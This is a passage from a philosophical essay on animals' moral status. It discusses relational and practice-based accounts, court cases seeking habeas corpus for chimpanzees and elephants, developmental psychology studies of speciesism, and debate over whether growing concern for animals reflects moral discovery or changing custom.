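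Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that properties still count, but only as they appear to us within a relationship, because nobody has access to what a thing is in itself. This argument seems to prove too much. We have no more direct access to a stranger's pain than to a pig's, yet few people would say that we project pain onto the stranger because we have already decided that she matters. The claim that people *always* decide whether a being matters before they attribute properties to it is also partly a claim about psychology, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh call for more studies of how people assign moral status.

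### Practices that leave someone out

If social practices decide who counts, it is hard to see how a practice could wrongly leave anyone out. McMahan presses this objection against Stephen Mulhall, a philosopher whose view resembles Diamond's. If people with severe cognitive disabilities have high moral status because our practice is to treat them as fellow human beings, then they had a lower status when societies hid them away in dismal institutions. McMahan finds this implication plainly unacceptable, because the view would make whatever we collectively do "automatically self-justifying".

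Diamond had raised a version of this objection herself. In a slave society, people learn what masters and slaves are from the way they live, so her view might seem to justify slavery. She replies that the idea of a slave depends on first recognising the slave as a person and then withholding some of what that normally involves, such as a full name or an ancestry that others acknowledge. A hard-headed slaveholder might call a neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but he wouldn't think him mad, as he would if the neighbour had freed his cows. The slaveholder can see the point of freeing slaves, so the practice of slavery already contains grounds for criticising it.

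The example also shows that such criticism may do little to help animals. If freeing the cows looks mad to everyone, critics in that society have no half-acknowledged sense that cows matter to appeal to. Diamond does find such a sense about animals in her own society. She quotes a vegetarian poem by Jane Legge about children who hear stories about animals and then eat them for dinner, and who learn to "Kiss the hamster; skin the mink". The poem can make readers uncomfortable only if they already care about some animals. Diamond admits that her approach is no use with someone who has no such feelings, but thinks that abstract principles of equality would move that person even less.

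Diamond is probably right about persuasion, but McMahan asked what makes the exclusion wrong, not how to talk people out of it. She answers that we can condemn callousness without having reasons that would count for everyone, including people with little imagination or sympathy. Blackburn would agree. Someone who takes this view can condemn a society in which nobody cares about cows, but they are then judging that society by their own responses, so its practices have not settled whether cows count.

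In reply to the charge of relativism, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that a status people establish together becomes a social fact, which no individual can change at will. They add that a society has to work out its standards cooperatively and keep renewing them. On this view, a single farmer can't decide that hens are things, but the hens aren't protected if everyone agrees with him.

People who think social practices decide which beings count have a better reply in an idea from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, that another being's presence calls for a response before we know anything about what it is. This lets them criticise industrial farming for hiding animals from the people who might respond to them. But if a hen has a claim even on people who have arranged never to meet her, those people's practices did not create that claim.

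Linder (2026), at the University of Vienna, tries to keep what is right about the appeal to practices while avoiding this difficulty. *Pets, Patients and Practical Reasoning* describes a veterinarian who meets three rabbits in a day. One is her daughter's pet, one is a patient, and one is eating her vegetables. The rabbits have similar capacities, so a follower of Singer would say they deserve equal consideration. Linder accepts this, and denies that calling the third rabbit a pest can justify the vet's treatment of it. But Linder argues that the vet still needs ideas such as "patient" to make sense of what she does, since nobody can understand herself as a vet without seeing some animals as patients. These ideas also let her examine herself. She might ask, for example, how someone who spends her days healing rabbits can put down poison for one.

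Eckl (2025), in *Taking Our Feelings Towards Animals Seriously*, is more suspicious of ordinary responses. Eckl argues that feelings belong in moral thinking but must be as open to correction as any other part of it. The example is a person who loves a cat and feeds it other animals. The person's feeling that the cat matters more might be a disguised selfish wish, so it can't count as evidence against a principle that treats all the animals equally.

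Linder's proposal meets McMahan's objection, but only because it no longer relies on practices to determine which treatment is justified. On this view, practices can shape what people notice about a rabbit and how they understand their dealings with it, but the rabbit's claim to consideration depends on its own characteristics.

### Elephants and the word "person"

Courts do confer status by decision. For more than a decade, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group, has asked them to issue writs of habeas corpus on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants. These writs require a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. One of the group's first requests was for Tommy, a chimpanzee in a small cage on a used-trailer lot in New York State. Fahey (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, explains that the group argued it was unlawful to confine Tommy at all, and didn't accuse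 his owners of cruelty or ask for better conditions.

In 2014, a New York appeals court refused to grant a chimpanzee a writ of habeas corpus, which is used to challenge unlawful detention, because chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties" or be held legally accountable for their actions. The court tied rights to duties through the idea of a social contract, much as Gauthier and Narveson did, and the same objection applies. Fahey, then a judge on New York's highest court, pointed out in 2018 that infants can't bear duties either, yet a parent can seek habeas corpus for a child.

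New York's Court of Appeals ruled five to two in 2022 that the writ of habeas corpus didn't cover Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera wrote long dissents. Wilson noted that judges had once used the writ to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property. In January 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court rejected a petition for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs, holding that only a person can seek the writ and that an elephant is not a person. The court added that its answer did not depend on how highly anyone regarded elephants.

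The Nonhuman Rights Project has continued to lose in court. Coleman (2026), in *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*, reports that the court declined to hear the group's case, although one justice, Elizabeth Welch, would have heard it because of the scientific evidence about chimpanzees' minds. In October 2026, a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected a petition on behalf of five elephants. In the court's opinion, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Kunselman (2026) calls the elephants chattels, or movable property, and adopts the trial judge's reasoning. The trial judge had found that two dictionaries defined "person" as a human being, and left any change to the legislature.

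The Pennsylvania case comes closest to what Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe. The state's definition of "person" includes corporations, partnerships and trusts. Lawmakers gave these bodies legal personhood because it was useful, without requiring evidence of consciousness, and they could give it to elephants too.

But legal personhood differs from moral status. If they were the same, one could wrong a partnership for its own sake but not an elephant. The judges who ruled against the elephants didn't equate the two either. The trial judge called the elephants "remarkable" and the group's goal laudable, and laws against cruelty protect many animals that are not legal persons. The rulings show that people can create a status by decision, and that a being without that status may still matter morally.

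People who want courts to confer the status also give reasons that don't depend on the courts. Fahey argues that the writ should depend on a being's "intrinsic nature", especially its autonomy, and cites evidence about how elephants think and communicate. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh might say that he first decided that elephants count and then looked for properties to justify this. Even so, his opponents can check the evidence. His test would probably help a hen less than an elephant, since it is based on autonomy and self-determination, not suffering.

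His brief supports Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who have lived for decades in a 1.5-acre enclosure at the Honolulu Zoo (McKay, 2026, *Hawaii's Highest Court Agrees To Hear Elephants' Bid for Freedom*). Hawaii's Supreme Court heard their case in November 2026 (Ladao, 2026, *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*) and had not ruled by early December. If the elephants win, they could gain a legal right to liberty that no US court has recognised for an animal. People could still disagree about whether the zoo had been wronging them all along.

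## Is growing concern for animals a discovery or a change of custom?

If Hawaii's Supreme Court frees the elephants Mari and Vaigai, some people will think the court has recognized a truth about elephants, and others will think public taste has changed. The same disagreement can arise over two centuries of growing concern for animals. Bentham complained in 1789 that the law neglected animals' interests. Britain passed an act against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and by 2023, according to Jaquet, activists in 28 countries were holding events for an annual World Day for the End of Speciesism. Some realists think such moral changes are evidence for moral facts. To assess their argument, we need to know what people believe about animals and whether they regard those beliefs as more than custom.

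### A school with no rules

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators tested whether children think hitting is wrong only because teachers forbid it. They asked children whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it, or if someone in authority allowed it. Children typically say that hitting would still be wrong, but that sitting in the wrong seat would be fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* calls this work enormously influential. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*, preschoolers already disagree with adults who permit hitting.

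Hussar and Harris (2009), in *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat*, applied the test to meat. They interviewed 48 American children aged 6 to 10: 16 who had chosen to be vegetarians in families that ate meat, 16 vegetarians from vegetarian families, and 16 meat-eaters. Every child named a kind of meat they didn't eat and explained why. All 16 who had chosen to be vegetarians mentioned the suffering or death of animals, as did 7 of the 16 from vegetarian families. None of the meat-eaters did; they talked about taste and health.

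The children then judged twelve short stories, first with no details about the school and then imagining "a school with no rules". Both times, all three groups thought stealing and pushing were worse than eating salad with one's fingers. They also thought eating meat was about as acceptable as colouring with a purple crayon. Even the children who had given up meat for the animals' sake didn't think it was wrong for others to eat it.

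In a second study, 55 children judged people who had made different commitments about eating meat. All three groups thought it was very bad for someone to eat meat after giving it up for moral reasons, less bad if the reasons were personal, and fine if the person had never given it up. Both groups of vegetarians said it would be very bad if they ate meat themselves.

Hussar and Harris suggest that some acts may be morally wrong only for people who have committed to avoiding them. Street's constructivism could allow this, since it bases reasons on each person's own values. But the suggestion fits poorly with what the children said about their diet. If eating a pig is wrong because pigs suffer, it shouldn't matter whether the person eating it has made a commitment. Perhaps the children thought people who had never made that commitment weren't to blame. Hussar and Harris doubt that the children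 were just protecting their parents, because vegetarians from vegetarian families were equally tolerant.

The imaginary school tests whether children think an act stays wrong when nobody forbids it. It reveals little about eating meat, because these children didn't think it was wrong for others to do so. Cruelty would be a better case. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Hussar and Harris in which most children judged physical violence against animals to be worse than hurting another child. That shows how seriously children take cruelty, but not whether they think permission would excuse it.

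Some philosophers doubt that the test picks out a distinct class of moral rules. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked people about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many more accepted the whipping if it happened three hundred years ago, when it was legal and common, than if it happened today. So people sometimes treat even a rule against serious harm as depending on the customs of the time. Many people may judge their ancestors' treatment of animals the same way.

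Children can pass the test without being realists. A child who says that hitting would be wrong in a school without rules thinks that its wrongness doesn't depend on a teacher, whereas realists hold that it doesn't depend on *anyone's* attitudes, including the child's. Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, lists objectivity and independence from authority as separate features of moral judgment, though he thinks moral judgments have both. Blackburn would also expect the children's answers, because people who object to hitting will still object to it when they imagine a school that allows it.

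### Can both sides be right?

Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested belief in objectivity more directly in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008). They showed people statements about facts, morality, conventions and taste, and told them that someone else disagreed. Participants then said whether the other person was mistaken or it was possible that neither was. On average, they treated moral statements as almost as objective as factual ones and much more objective than matters of taste. But their answers varied by topic, and they were more willing to call someone mistaken about robbing a bank than about abortion.

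A critic could object that such answers are hard to interpret, since someone might say that two people can both be right about abortion because she imagines them thinking of different circumstances. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright designed the study reported in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020) to address worries about the earlier research. Most of their participants denied that there were objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depended both on their own beliefs and on the dominant beliefs in their culture.

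Eating meat probably resembles abortion more than bank robbery in this respect. Hussar and Harris describe a 1981 study in which young pregnant women who treated abortion as a moral matter tended to think life began at conception, while those who treated it as a personal choice tended to think it began at birth. Beliefs about a hen's experiences may similarly affect whether someone sees buying eggs as a moral matter.

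Such surveys can count against a theory of what people mean. Error theorists say that people who make moral judgments are trying to state objective facts. If Pölzler and Wright's participants are typical, most people aren't trying to do that, and "it is wrong to cage hens" could be true in the sense they intend. Some realists argue that morality seems objective to ordinary people, so anyone who denies this objectivity bears the burden of proof. Pölzler and Wright think their result may shift that burden to the realist. But surveys of opinion can't settle whether moral facts exist, because people could be mistaken about that, as they once were about whether the Earth moved.

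Philosophers are more inclined to believe in moral facts. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism (David Bourget and David Chalmers, *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). About 1,800 philosophers took part, less than a quarter of those invited. The survey also asked whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. About 48% thought both were permissible, 27% thought products such as eggs were permissible but animals were not, and 18% thought neither was.

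Since 62% and 48% add up to more than 100%, some of the realists must think eating animals is permissible, unless very different people answered the two questions. Philosophers know the arguments better than most people, which gives their opinions some weight. But someone who doubts that there are moral truths may be less likely to spend a career studying ethics.

### Two sinking boats

Psychologists have also measured how much people value animals by asking them to choose between lives. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) asked participants which of two sinking boats they would save, and let them answer that they couldn't decide. The main study included 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults, all in the United States.

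| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | 35% saved the human, 28% the dog | 85% saved the human, 8% the dog |
| One human or one pig | 57% saved the human, 18% the pig | 93% saved the human, 3% the pig |
| One human or 100 dogs | 71% saved the dogs | 61% saved the human |

The children seem to have been making moral judgments as well as expressing preferences, such as a liking for dogs. In a smaller study, 61 children and 64 adults instead had to say what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do, and the results were similar. Children and adults also gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can suffer, so the difference between the two groups doesn't seem to come from different beliefs about animals' minds.

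Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) found the same difference between children and adults in a study of 412 people in Poland, using dogs and chimpanzees. Caviola and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of species from that of intelligence, with 122 participants in the United States and 185 in Spain. They told a story in which magical snow had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all could feel pain equally. Choosing to save the person scored −1, choosing the monkey +1, and indecision 0. When a clever person and an equally clever monkey were drowning, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. The Spanish averages were −0.60 and −0.18. Adults therefore seem to favour humans partly because they are human, and children seem to do so less. However, Spanish children and adults did not differ significantly when the choice was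 between one person and five monkeys.

Attitudes to farm animals show a similar pattern. In *The Development of Speciesism*, McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022) surveyed 479 people in Britain: 119 children aged about 10, 181 young adults aged 18 to 21, and 179 adults aged 29 to 59. On a five-point scale of how well people should treat pigs, the children averaged 4.49, the young adults 3.97 and the older adults 4.17. The three groups gave almost identical answers about dogs. On a six-point scale of how acceptable it is to eat animals, the children averaged 3.35, the young adults 4.21 and the older adults 4.06, although 87% of the children ate meat.

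McGuire and colleagues also found that the children scored lower on a scale of speciesism, but it isn't clear what that scale measures. Piazza, in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, points out that five of the six items on the original adult version measure approval of uses of animals, such as keeping them in circuses. Someone could approve of circuses because she thinks the animals enjoy them, while still giving equal weight to equal suffering. The choice between boats avoids this problem, but people can favour humans without any considered view about moral status. Jaquet makes the same point about racism, with the example of a white man who despises black people but has never thought about anyone's moral status.

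Nearly all of this evidence comes from Western countries. A broader study, *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness* (2026), questioned 1,025 people aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults in 33 urban and rural communities. According to the Max Planck Society's *How people see animals* (2025), most participants thought animals can think and feel, but that they think differently from humans. Children and adolescents in cities were more likely than those in the countryside to say that animals think and feel. The study was about animals' minds, so it doesn't show whether children outside the West would also save the dog.

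Wilks and Caviola suggest that people learn the strong preference for humans from their society, perhaps during adolescence. This would make the belief that humans matter much more look like a custom, but it wouldn't prove that it is one, since people also learn arithmetic from their society. A realist who thinks adults undervalue pigs can say that adults learn to ignore something children see, while a realist who thinks adults are right can say that children haven't yet learned what makes a human life so valuable. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* similarly separates psychology from ethics, treating the claim that people favour humans because of their species as a testable hypothesis and the claim that they shouldn't do so as a moral claim.

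The studies of children also make it hard to see a society's history as a kind of growing up. In Neldner, Crimston and colleagues' *The developmental origins of moral concern* (2018), 151 children aged 4 to 10 placed pictures of people, animals and parts of the environment in circles that stood for different levels of concern. Older children showed more concern for humans relative to other forms of life. If concern for animals has grown over the centuries, societies have changed in the opposite direction from these children.

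### Huemer's case for discovery

The American philosopher Michael Huemer argues from moral change to moral realism in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016). He points out that over the last few centuries, many societies have come to reject slavery, torture, wars of conquest and the subjection of women. The changes have a common direction, towards treating individuals as equals and using less violence against them. Applied to animals, the argument runs roughly as follows:

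1. Concern for animals has widened in many societies, as part of a larger trend towards including more beings.
2. The trend is too fast for natural selection to explain.
3. It often went against the interests of the people whose views changed, so self-interest doesn't explain it well either.
4. If there are moral facts and people can gradually come to recognise them, a trend like this is what we would expect.
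5. So the trend is evidence that there are such facts.

Johnston's argument from shame relies on the conviction that people were late to see what they owed animals. Huemer's argument relies only on the historical trend, which an anti-realist can accept. But an anti-realist can't answer Huemer just by pointing out that natural selection shaped human feelings, because human genes have changed too little since Bentham's time to explain the trend.

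But moral realism alone doesn't predict growing concern for animals. If Aquinas was right that animals are instruments for human use, people who now worry about hens are moving away from the truth. The argument therefore supports the more specific claim that there are moral facts, that they include duties to animals, and that people can discover this.

How much the growing concern for animals supports the discovery view depends on how well other explanations account for it. Suppose someone starts out thinking that discovery is as likely as its rivals combined, and that discovery would make the trend 60% likely. If the rivals would make it only 10% likely, she should become 86% confident in discovery, because 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) is about 0.86. If they would make it 50% likely, she should become only 55% confident. The figures are invented, but they show why the dispute is mostly about how well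 the rivals explain the trend.

### Wealth, consistency and new facts

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer one rival explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people evolved to adjust their morality to their surroundings. People tend to confine their concern to their own group where disease, violence and scarcity make strangers dangerous, and can extend it to others where life is safer and richer. Buchanan and Powell count better treatment of animals as a leading example of this wider concern. A family that needs an ox to plough its field has good reason not to think much about the ox's interests, but can consider them with little sacrifice once it owns a tractor.

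A realist can reply that wealth explains why people were *able* to care about animals but not why they did. Rich people could have used their security to care about inanimate objects instead. The obvious explanation is that animals cry out and struggle when hurt, and people respond with sympathy. A realist may say that sympathy is how people detect the badness of pain. But wealth and sympathy would produce the same trend whether or not sympathy detects anything.

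Buchanan and Powell also think that people can examine their own rules and notice when they apply them inconsistently. Singer's appeal to consistency relies on this ability, and it could spread concern for animals even if there were no moral facts. Realists might say that people usually restore consistency by caring more about animals, rather than less about other people, because they can see that suffering matters. But people also have a selfish reason to do this, because they would be less protected under a principle that allowed others to ignore suffering.

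New information about animals' minds could also have changed how people treat them without changing people's basic values. That would be a discovery about animals, not about morality. It probably doesn't explain the whole change, because few people ever shared Descartes's view that animals feel nothing, and the children and adults in the boat studies disagreed about what to do despite similar beliefs about animals' minds. However, a difference between age groups today may not have the same cause as a change over two centuries.

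Huemer's argument is stronger if societies changed independently, because societies that copy each other can repeat the same mistake. Modern campaigners for animals read the same books and borrow each other's laws, so their agreement across many countries is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Older traditions are more independent. Porphyry defended animals in the third century, and Jains in India had forbidden harming them long before. Neither had modern wealth, which is evidence against wealth being the only explanation for concern about animals. But Jains linked harmlessness to rebirth, and Porphyry linked it to becoming like a god, so many modern realists would have to say that they reached a true conclusion partly from false beliefs.

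### More concern and more cages

People also kill far more animals than they used to. Figures from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization imply that people slaughtered roughly 8 billion land animals for meat in 1961 and more than 80 billion in 2022. The human population grew less than threefold in that time, so the number killed per person rose from between two and three a year to about ten. Most are chickens, which partly explains the rise, because it takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one steer. But many of those chickens live in crowded sheds of a kind that few farmers had in Bentham's day.

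A person can care about hens and still buy cheap eggs, so it seems too quick to conclude that concern for animals hasn't grown. McGuire, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *Early Attempts to Stop Eating Meat*, asked 1,063 British people aged 18 to 26 whether they had thought about giving up meat while growing up. Nearly half, 516, said they had. Half of those went on to give it up, but only 68 said they had stopped permanently. In a follow-up survey of 461 people who had thought about it, 29% said concern for animals first prompted them, more than gave any other reason. Those who went back to meat most often cited taste and health, though family influence and convenience also mattered. Parents' support strongly predicted whether a child managed to stop. The survey relied on people's memories.

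These young people's concern seems to have given way when acting on it became difficult. If concern for animals depends mainly on wealth and custom, we would expect people to protect animals first where protection costs little, and to protect them less if they became poorer. This fits the history fairly well. Britain banned beating cattle, which brings owners little profit, long before anyone in Europe banned the barren battery cage, which makes eggs cheaper. But realists can explain the same order. People tend to be slow to admit a truth that will cost them money, and slower still to act on it, so a society discovering what it owed to hens might also leave the cages until last.
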